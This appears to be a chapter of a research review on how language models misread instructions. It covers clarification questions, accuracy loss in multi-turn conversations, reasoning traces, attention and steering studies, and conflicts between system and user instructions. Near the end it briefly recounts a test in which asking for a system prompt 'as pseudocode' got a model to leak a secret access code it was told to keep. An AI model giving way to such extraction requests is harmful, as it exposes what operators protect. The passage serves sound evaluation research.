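The scores without questions exaggerate how badly the agents understood the jobs. The tests rely on a specific start command and output format, so sensible software with a different command would fail. The instructions also told the agents to ask about such details, so the results show how well they ask when told to and leave open whether they would ask unprompted.

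Li, Wang and colleagues also tested understanding separately from programming. After the conversation with the client, one copy of the agent answered questions about what the client wanted, while another wrote the software. Depending on the model, the first copy gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Those errors are misreadings, or at least failures to retain what the client said. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but the software failed its test, which looks more like an execution failure. An agent that asks the right question can therefore still misunderstand the answer or fail to implement it.

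### Looking things up before asking

Many gaps don't need a question, because the model can look up the answer. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car voice assistant that has 58 tools, including navigation, email and the driver's stored preferences. When a driver asks for a route to Paris and there are three, the assistant should check the preferences. If they show that this driver always takes the fastest route, it should choose that one. Otherwise it should ask. The assistant fails if it acts too early or asks the driver for something it could have found in the car's data.

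The test includes 50 ambiguous tasks, and each model tried every task three times:

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning on) | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 22% |

GPT-5 solved 36% of the tasks reliably and never solved another 32%. It found the right approach to the remaining 32% only some of the time, so inability alone doesn't explain those failures. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they analysed to acting before it had the necessary information. It sometimes chose a route or asked the driver without checking first. Telling such a model to ask more often, or less often, would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

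Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, and errors by the simulated driver caused failures on four of them. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Choosing which question to ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to decide when to ask and what. It watches another model handle simulated customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. After each action it can put a question to the customer or stay silent. Its reward for asking question Q and receiving answer A is

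R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

Here x is the conversation so far, G is a written statement of what the customer really wants, and L is now the length of G in tokens. P is the probability the small model assigns to G. The reward is positive if the answer makes G easier to predict, negative if it makes G harder to predict, and zero if the model asks nothing. A reward of 0.15, about the average after 200 training steps, means each token of G became about 16% more likely (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16).

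During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

With this helper, the average success rate of five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the helper asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate fell from 23.6% to 23.0%. The helper's gain is small and was measured on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, but it appeared with all five agents. It was larger on the airline tasks, even though the training used only shop tasks.

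The reward also requires knowing the customer's real goal in advance. That is easy in a simulation, but a company with real customers would have to find a substitute. Deng and colleagues tried an obvious one with one agent: they had a language model judge the quality of each question. The agent's success rate was 13.2%, lower than the 15.4% it achieved when it asked no questions.

### The case against frequent questions

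A question takes the user's time, and it can also make the answer worse. Mu and colleagues compared their method, ClarifyGPT, with GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, clear or not. With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT solved 80.8% of the MBPP exercises and GPT-Engineer solved 73.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to needless questions, which burden the user and can lead the model off the subject. But the two tools also write their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking less often.

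Deng and colleagues raised the limit on how many questions agents could ask per task. One agent's success rate climbed from about 15% to just over 21%, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose further. They suggest that the extra exchanges add distracting material to the conversation.

The quality of the questions matters too. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, penalises vague or repeated questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. Someone who uses an agent to avoid thinking about file formats will not want to answer a list of questions about them, and may not know the answers. In a car, every question also distracts the driver. If the need for a question only becomes clear three hours into a job, the user may have gone home.

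Asking questions can only help with failures caused by missing information, and these may be a minority. When Deng and colleagues gave one of their weaker agents the customer's full intent at the start, its success rate was still only 18%.

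## Tasks explained over several messages

Users often add missing details without being asked. For example, someone requests a sorting function, looks at the result, and adds in a second message that the order should be descending. The model then has the same information as if the user had put it all in one message, but models do much worse when the details arrive over several messages.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Anyone can repeat the test with the code from Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

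### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues took questions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. It became five messages:

1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
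4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the goal, and the others make sense in any order. If a model answers after the fourth piece, before the melting is mentioned, its answer will be three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the task and sends the first one. If the reply contains an answer, the system grades it. If the answer is wrong or missing, the simulated user sends the piece that best fits the conversation, slightly reworded. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers correctly or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, so the model gets several tries, but it isn't told that more details are coming.

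As a control, Laban and colleagues also put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. If rewording the question had lost information, scores would have fallen here too.

They tested 15 models on about 600 questions, with ten runs of each version, which made more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test:

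| Task | Original question | Pieces in one message | Pieces in separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Write commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarise about 20 documents, with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

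Across all the models, scores with the list were 95.1% of the original, while separate messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. The drop is relative, so a fall from 90 to 55 counts as 39%.

The effect didn't appear in a seventh task, translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences give the model more to translate but don't change what it has already translated, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

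### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each question ran ten times, Laban and colleagues could also measure how much the results varied. If a question's scores are S₁ to S_N, then:

- average performance P = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ
- *aptitude* A = the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does when things go well
- *unreliability* U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th

They illustrate the difference with ten pass-or-fail questions:

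| Results over ten runs | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine questions always right, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always right, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine right six or seven times in ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the real results look more like the last row than the middle one. Models could still do most of the tasks some of the time, which makes lack of ability an unlikely cause.

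"Unreliability" describes how the failures are spread but doesn't explain them. On a pass-or-fail question, any model that succeeds between two and eight times in ten gets the maximum unreliability score of 100. A model that goes from almost always succeeding to succeeding about half the time on every question will look extremely unreliable, whatever the reason.

Turning down the randomness with which GPT-4o picks its words cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the whole question at once. When the question was split over several messages, unreliability was still 29.7 even with the randomness of both the model and the simulated user set to zero. Some variation remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

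### A conversation about pastries

Laban and colleagues print one failed conversation in full. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest they tested.

1. The user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model makes up four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories.
2. The user says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its invented pastries and guesses 85 calories each.
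3. Andrew also baked 300 mini blueberry muffins. The model guesses 120 calories each.
4. A mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one. The model recalculates the croissant and its other inventions.
5. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories. The model correctly works out 200 for a mini roll and 40,000 for all of them.
6. A normal blueberry muffin has 450. The model correctly works out 150 for a mini muffin and 45,000 for all of them, and stops there.

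The right answer is 85,000. The model never added the two numbers, so it answered a narrower question than the one in the first message. This was a misreading because the model had all the information it needed by then.

The conversation only partly illustrates what it is supposed to, which is a model keeping its early assumptions. The model kept assuming a croissant until the fourth message, but it dropped its guesses of 85 and 120 calories as soon as the user gave the real figures, and no invented pastry affected the final number. Its last mistake was an answer that no longer reflected the user's wish for a total.

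### Newer models

In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. The earlier 39% drop was measured against the original questions, whereas The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with giving all the pieces in one message. Measured that way, the earlier drop would have been about 36%.

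Results from other researchers vary widely. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 lost 53% of its score on Python when given instructions in pieces, but DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning lost only 20%. They had put the pieces into a logical order, so a confusing order can't be the main cause of the drop.

The latest figures come from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, published in November 2026. On all 107 database questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.6% with the pieces in one message and 56.1% with them in separate messages, a relative drop of only 12%. GPT-4o-mini lost more than half its score on this task in the original test, but it had scored about 90% with the pieces in one message, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way. None of these tests includes the models of autumn 2026.

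### Do models get stuck on their own answers?

Laban and colleagues attribute models' misreading of tasks explained over several messages to answering too early. A model assumes the details it hasn't yet been given, then builds on its first answer instead of starting again.

One piece of evidence is how early the model first tries to answer. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. However, a correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct first attempt always falls in the last turn. If the researchers based the fifths on each conversation's actual length, as their description suggests, this rule alone produces part of the gap.

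The length of the answers is better evidence. Correct Python functions averaged 850 characters when the question was split over several messages and 668 when it was asked all at once, as one would expect if models patch their old code when a new requirement arrives.

Laban and colleagues also tried adding a final message that said the model's answers had been wrong and listed all the pieces of the task again. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. They therefore advise users to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message.

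The most direct test is to delete the model's earlier replies and keep the user's messages. *Agentic Context Management* did this with GPT-5-mini, using about 20 conversations per task:

| Task | Full conversation | Model's replies deleted | Pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Python | 15.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Database | 4.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Commands | 34.8% | 82.6% | 87.0% |

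The researchers chose questions that the model had usually failed, which explains the low starting scores and may exaggerate the gains. But deleting the replies also helped on the full set of database questions, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 56.1% to 69.2%.

When the replies in between were deleted, the models did about as well as with a single list, even though the pieces were still spread over several messages. So splitting a task across messages seems to do little harm by itself, and most of the damage seems to come from the replies.

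Those replies can also distort a second model's reading of the task. In the same paper, a second model listed the user's requirements, checked the conversation against them and added its analysis. When this model made the list from the user's messages alone, GPT-5-mini's score on the Python questions rose from 16% to 53%. When it could also see the earlier replies, the score was 11%. These are single runs on a small set, but they suggest that a wrong early answer affects what a model takes the task to be as well as how well it carries the task out.

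Deleting the model's replies doesn't help with every task. In simulated customer-service calls, where the results of a model's diagnostic checks appear only in its own replies, every model scored zero when those replies were deleted.

### Or do they assume an average user?

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They accept that models guess early, but consider this a sensible result of training models to be helpful. The real trouble, in their view, is that people express themselves in individual ways, and a model that doesn't know the user assumes an average one. They argue as follows:

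1. Users leave out part of what they mean, so the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify the task.
2. A model fills the gap with what an average user would want.
3. A larger model only learns the average user more precisely, which doesn't help with anyone else.
4. Models of all sizes lose about the same share of their score.

They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, and that the system needs a record of how the user usually communicates. (They built a "Mediator" that uses such a record to rewrite requests.)

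The first premise is true early in the conversation, since no model can know about Andrew's 200 cinnamon rolls before the user mentions them. But a conversation counts as a failure only after the simulated user has no pieces of the task left to reveal, and in a manual check, its messages conveyed their piece in full 96% of the time. So the model nearly always has the information by the last turn.

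Liu and colleagues state the premise in terms of entropy. H(I | C) is the average amount of information, in bits, that a reader would still need to identify the intent I after reading the conversation C. If the user's messages are u₁ to uₙ and the model's replies are a₁ to aₙ₋₁, then

H(I | u₁…uₙ, a₁…aₙ₋₁) ≤ H(I | u₁…uₙ).

On average, extra text can't leave an ideal reader knowing less. Models that get all the pieces of a task in one list keep 95.1% of their score, so the list must leave out little of what they need. The full conversation contains the same pieces, so it must leave out little too, and missing information can't be what limits models at the end of it. Liu and colleagues come close to conceding this later in their paper, where they say the model usually has the facts but can't tell how the user wants them applied.

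They do have a good point that a model could reasonably take silence as approval, since the simulated user never objected to the croissant. A list in one message avoids this problem and makes clear that the request is complete. But GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the full list came at the end of an old conversation, even though the message said outright that its earlier answers were wrong.

The idea of the average user may explain where some first guesses come from. But this test can't show that differences between people matter, because the same model plays every user. A record of a user's habits also wouldn't show how many muffins Andrew baked. One rule that Liu and colleagues' own system learned was to take figures only from the user and ignore the AI's replies, which is a remedy for the problem Laban and colleagues describe.

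The third premise depends on the first. A better model can make better use of information the user has supplied, but if that information were missing, a larger model could only make a better guess.

The fourth rests on a misread number. Liu and colleagues reanalysed the results of the 15 models and reported a constant "relative performance degradation" of about 60%, but that is the share of the score that the models kept. It ranged from 50.5% for OLMo 2 13B to 66.1% for Llama 4 Scout, so the losses were between 34% and 50%. They were right that size made little difference among those models, since Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.5%. But that is a pattern in one generation of models and doesn't prove a limit. In Liu and colleagues' own Python test, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost different amounts, which also doesn't look like a fixed penalty.

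### Training that closes most of the gap

The claim that training can't solve the problem has since run into direct counterevidence. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. They first taught each model to hold back or ask for details until it had enough information. Then they used the model as its own teacher. It read the same problem once as a list and once as a split conversation, and training reduced the difference between its predictions for the final answer:

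loss = (1/|Y|) × Σₜ D(p_list,ₜ, p_split,ₜ)

Y is the set of token positions in the answer, p is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split maths problems from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it had originally scored with a list. The first stage alone raised the score to 55.6%, so learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. Across the five models, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. None of the models had a record of the user's past behaviour.

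Chen and colleagues built their training conversations with the same method as the test, so the models partly learned the habits of one particular user, the simulated one, as Liu and colleagues could object. But the skill carried over to database queries and software commands after further training on at most 201 examples. In a small additional test, the trained Llama 3.1 8B also coped with a user who gave false figures and corrected them later. It is still unknown whether it would cope with real people.

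### How lifelike is the simulated user?

Laban and colleagues think that their test understates the problem, because their simulated user eventually supplies every detail and never changes any, and real people are less cooperative. But real people also point out mistakes, which the simulated user rarely did. Someone who asked about Andrew's pastries and got a chocolate croissant in the answer would probably say that there wasn't one. It is therefore hard to say whether the true loss is larger or smaller than the test found.

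Few people would reveal a request in such tiny pieces, but even two pieces made GPT-4o much less reliable. When Laban and colleagues cut 31 of the longer instructions into two to eight pieces, its unreliability rose from 19 with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Incomplete first messages also seem to be common. In an earlier version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which people were given complete test questions to put to a chatbot in their own words, and passed on the whole question only 34% of the time.

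Real conversations are more varied than the test, however. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs and classified 36.4% of users' follow-up messages as requests that a model could answer without seeing any earlier messages. They also had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer follow-ups without seeing their own earlier replies. The answers were slightly worse overall because users sometimes refer to those replies, for example to say that the second reference in a list is wrong. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping it in full.

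The logs also contain the kind of error that Laban and colleagues describe. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data in two dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to an alternative method. When the model's old answer was included in the conversation, it carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, which caused a bug in the new code. Without the old answer, the model wrote the code correctly.

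## What reasoning traces and attention show about causes

A model's earlier replies can cause errors in its later ones, as happened with the leftover UMAP setting. A reasoning trace might do the same, because the model also writes it and then works from it. It might also help, because the model can list the requirements before it starts. In results so far, reasoning made most models worse at altered puzzles but generally helped with the unusual instructions in Inverse IFEval.

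### Does reasoning help with ordinary constraints?

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another. Thirteen answered each prompt twice, once directly and once after being told to think step by step about the constraints. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reasoning built in, and the paper compared them with their non-reasoning counterparts.

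On IFEval, thinking step by step lowered 12 of the 13 scores and raised only Mixtral's. On ComplexBench it lowered all of them, by between 0.1 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 10 points for Llama 3.2 1B. The two models with built-in reasoning lost less than 2 points on either test, which could be chance. Most of the decline came from asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step, so these results are weak evidence about the reasoning models people use now.

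The researchers also read the answers whose results had changed and found that reasoning helped with exact wording and format. For example, when a cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop only when it answered without reasoning. But when models reasoned, they more often exceeded word limits or added explanations that broke a rule.

The two failures that the paper prints in full are odd, though. One prompt asked for an exact repetition of "the request above", followed by a hotel advertisement without commas. The reasoning model misread "above" slightly and also repeated the sentence that contained those words, which has a comma. The other prompt asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but the response failed because the *trace* contained commas. The program probably didn't grade traces in general, since Claude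 would then surely have lost more than 0.4 points on IFEval, but this error may explain part of the drop.

Li and colleagues tried four remedies:

- *Worked examples.* They put a few corrected failures in the prompt. This raised six of the 13 IFEval scores and lowered seven, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3 to 44.5.
- *Self-reflection.* The model checked its answer against the constraints and revised it if necessary. Ten IFEval scores rose, but most ComplexBench scores fell.
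- *Self-selection.* The model decided whether a prompt needed reasoning. This raised every ComplexBench score but changed most IFEval scores by 2 points or less. Models chose to reason too often.
- *A classifier.* A separate small model, trained anew for each model tested, predicted from the prompt whether reasoning would help. This raised 11 IFEval scores.

All these gains are relative to reasoning every time. The table includes the simplest remedy, which is to answer directly:

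| IFEval score | Direct answer | Reasoning | Reasoning and self-reflection | Reasoning when the classifier advises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 55.1 |

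Ten of the 13 models scored higher with a direct answer than with the classifier, even though the researchers recommend the classifier as the best remedy overall. Self-reflection raised three of the four strongest closed or very large models above their direct scores. Checking a finished draft seems more useful than planning one, at least for simple constraints and models good enough to notice their own mistakes.

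A later test, *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), found a small benefit from reasoning. It gave 13 model configurations 600 business queries with detailed rules about tone, format and scope. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 rules without reasoning and 1,094 with it. GPT-5, a reasoning model, broke the fewest, at 660. The paper concludes that reasoning significantly improves compliance, but Claude Sonnet 4, which also judged the responses, broke only 731 rules without reasoning and GPT-4.1 broke 782, while DeepSeek-R1 broke 1,061 with reasoning. I take the two studies together to mean that built-in reasoning can modestly help or hurt compliance with ordinary constraints, and that the choice of model matters more.

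### Traces that ignore instructions about themselves

Reasoning models are much worse at following a ban on commas when it covers the reasoning trace than when it covers only the answer. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in six open models. They combined 300 maths and science questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to reason in Hindi, in capitals, without commas or within a word limit, and then gave the models the same instructions about the answer.

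On average, the models followed instructions 57.3% of the time in their answers but only 15.6% of the time in their reasoning traces. The best model, Qwen3-235B, did so 78.7% and 25.0% of the time. No model produced a trace in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of its answers when told to. Some of the compliant traces may have been accidental, because each word limit was set so that a fifth of the model's usual traces would already meet it.

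A model can restate an instruction correctly and still break it, which differs from misreading the task. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. Its trace began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which describes the instruction accurately but already exceeds the limit. Its answer, 15, was correct. DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned in the requested language every time, so it can follow an instruction about its own reasoning.

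The more likely reason models break rules about the form of their reasoning traces is that training mostly rewards the final answer, not the trace's form. Extra training on suitable examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%, which is still poor. A trace's description of the task is better evidence of whether the model misread it than whether the trace follows rules about form.

### What attention measures

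Some researchers look inside the model instead. When a model computes its next token, it draws on information from earlier tokens, and *attention* sets how much it takes from each one. The model gives every earlier token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the rest. Each layer computes these weights many times in parallel, in units called *heads*, and different heads attend to different things.

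Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the words that state the constraints, then averaged the attention weight on those words over all heads and layers. This average was usually lower during the answer when the model had reasoned first, and the drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse. They infer that reasoning distracts the model from the constraints. They show attention results for two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

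Attention to the constraints drops partly because the trace lengthens the context. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each gets 0.5%. After it writes a 300-token trace, each of the 500 tokens gets 0.2%, so attention to the constraints has fallen by more than half without any distraction. If the trace repeats the constraints, the model can also read them there. Dilution alone seems to do little harm, because the researchers found almost no relationship between a trace's length and its effect on the score. The remaining evidence is the difference between the better and worse answers, which is only suggestive.

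### When obvious constraints cost correct answers

A study from January 2026 found what looks like the opposite. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, asked whether constraints make a model worse at the task itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a set of problems and keep only those it solves.
2. Describe features of each correct answer, such as its length, method, tone, layout and choice of words.
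3. Turn five of those features into constraints and add them to the prompt. The model has already shown that it can meet them.
4. Count how many of the problems it still solves.

The resulting percentage is the *SustainScore*. These are the scores for five of the 21 models:

| Model | Maths | Questions combining several facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
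| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9 | 78.9 | 61.2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

The true effect of the constraints is smaller than these figures suggest. A model will have only narrowly solved some of the selected problems, and any change to the prompt will make it fail a few of them. Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems for six models to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. They call the drop negligible, but it averaged 5.4%, compared with 10.6% for the constraints. So about half the loss in maths comes from merely changing the prompt. They didn't run this check on the other two kinds of task.

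Some code failures also have a simple explanation. One prompt gave the exact name of the function to write and required a function or variable name to contain "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash got the logic right but put the word into the function's name, which then no longer matched the one in the prompt. Naming a variable "close" would have satisfied both requirements.

Some failures are less superficial. In one school problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had to write at least 18 sentences, correctly found 40, 36 and 46 but gave their total as 86 instead of 122, apparently leaving out Monic's 36. It clearly interpreted the problem correctly, so this is an execution failure. In a separate maths experiment with required keywords, eight models included over 94% of the words on average but solved only 84% of the problems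 they had solved before.

The researchers then measured attention on maths problems in seven models. For each head, they took the smallest set T of tokens that together received half the attention, and compared the share of constraint tokens in T with their share of the whole context:

score = (|T ∩ S| / |T|) / (|S| / N)

S is the set of constraint tokens and N is the number of tokens in the context. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens appear in T as often as expected by chance. Averaged over the last four layers, the scores were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model attends too much to the constraints and too little to the problem.

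### Too little attention or too much?

The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things:

| | Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Breaking a constraint | Getting the maths problem wrong |
| What they compare | The same prompt with and without reasoning | Right and wrong answers |
| What they measure | Average weight on constraint tokens | How far constraint tokens are over-represented among the most attended |
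| Layers | All | Last four |
| Adjusts for context length | No | Yes |

A model could well break constraints when it attends to them too little and get sums wrong when it attends to them too much. But neither study shows that attention caused the failures.

The cause could run the other way. A model that has finished its sum after ten sentences and needs eight more will probably attend to the length requirement again, and the padding may cause the mistakes. A third factor could also produce both, since an awkward constraint may attract attention and make the problem harder. The adjustment for length raises the score as N grows, even if the share of constraint tokens in T stays the same, so if wrong answers tend to be longer, their scores will be higher near the end for that reason alone. An attention weight also shows only how much information a head takes from a token, not what the model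 does with it.

A better test is to change the attention and see what happens. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, in all heads and layers. This multiplies those tokens' weights by e^B before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If an instruction has 10% of the attention and e^B is 5, its share rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, and the share of everything else drops from 90% to 64%.

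On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, such as adopting an emotion or a persona, boosting attention to the instruction worked as well as or better than the other methods tested, including simply giving the instruction. Too large a boost makes the model neglect details of the user's question. The results fit both attention studies and are evidence that attention to an instruction affects compliance. They don't show that ordinary failures come from too little attention, because a boost could help even when a failure has another cause. The tasks also provide little evidence about word counts or arithmetic, and the main model dates from 2024.

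### Looking for a signal of compliance

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, tested whether a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, predict whether its answer will follow the instructions. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that makes this prediction from a weighted sum w · h of the activations h. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers then shifted the activations along this direction by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the size of the shift.

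The probe worked on tasks it hadn't seen but was close to chance on new types of instruction. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction raised compliance by only 2 to 6 percentage points in four small models. The direction was also related more to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard it was. Misreading could therefore be a cause, since some wordings seem to make compliance less likely before the model has written anything. Dong and colleagues' classifier for IFEval++ found a similar early signal in a newer model.

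The failure on new types of instruction suggests that models have no general mechanism for following instructions. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) reached the same conclusion in *How LLMs Follow Instructions* by probing three models on nine tasks, and they argue that models coordinate separate skills. A natural alternative is therefore to target one instruction at a time. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) subtract a model's activations without an instruction from its activations with that instruction, then add the difference back in later. This improves compliance with constraints such as output format.

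Success with this kind of *steering* is easy to overinterpret. In *Who is In Charge?*, an experiment on conflicting instructions, steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, and steering in random directions also raised compliance. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also tested random directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering can produce the right output without recreating the state that normally leads to it. Transplanting the natural activation at a single layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers.

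Two other results from 2026 bear more directly on misreading. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* traces differences in behavior between prompts for the same task to how strongly the prompts activate certain attention heads. At least some failures occur because representations of other tasks compete with the right one and weaken it. One would expect to find roughly this competition inside a model that recites the Tower of Hanoi solution when told that the puzzle is something else, but nobody seems to have checked.

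The other result comes from *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), which studied models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. These models sometimes go for a habitual object instead of the one named. The paper proposed that a learned habit and the instruction compete inside the model. Shifting the habit's signal towards the named object made the robot follow instructions much more often, and so did amplifying the instruction's signal. Two separate interventions with the predicted effect are stronger evidence than one, but the warnings about steering still apply, and a chat model may work differently.

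### Where conflicts between instructions go wrong

Reasoning traces can show at which step a failure arises, even if they don't show the mechanism. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish failures at three steps: identifying the instructions, deciding which has priority, and carrying out the decision. They placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between a system instruction and a lower-ranking user message that conflicted with it, and used a program to check each answer. A language model then compared the trace for each wrong answer with the known conflict and recorded the earliest step that failed.

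Instructions are hard to identify because the same text can be an instruction in one context and content to be processed in another. For example, an email might ask when a company's next product will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model only has to report the question. If the user wants the emails answered, the question becomes a request for the release date, which a system instruction may forbid the model to reveal.

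For rules about format and wording, the type of failure depended on how far apart the conflicting messages were. When they were next to each other, Qwen3.6-35B's traces usually mentioned both but gave priority to the wrong one. With more text in between, the traces increasingly left out or misstated the system instruction. Gemma-4-31B showed the same shift but failed less often overall. By this measure, the problem shifts from judgement to misreading as a conversation gets longer, even though the instruction and the conflict stay the same.

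The results were different for safety rules. Qwen3.6 still mostly chose the wrong priority, Gemma rarely failed, and most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came at the last step. In one such failure, the system instruction contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, a rough outline of a program. The model noted in its reasoning trace that the access code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

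The classification depends on what the model writes down. A trace that never mentions an instruction counts as a failure to identify it, although the model may have processed the instruction without comment. Recording only the earliest failure also tends to increase that category, since a trace that omits an instruction can't count as anything else. Kariyappa and Suh treat traces as evidence without assuming they are complete. Of the three categories, failures to carry out a decision are the most reliably classified, because the trace contains the correct decision. The shift towards omitted instructions in long conversations would fit a loss of attention to the system message, but they didn't measure attention. Boosting attention to the system message in those same conversations would be a fairly direct test.

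## Agents that rewrite or split the prompt first

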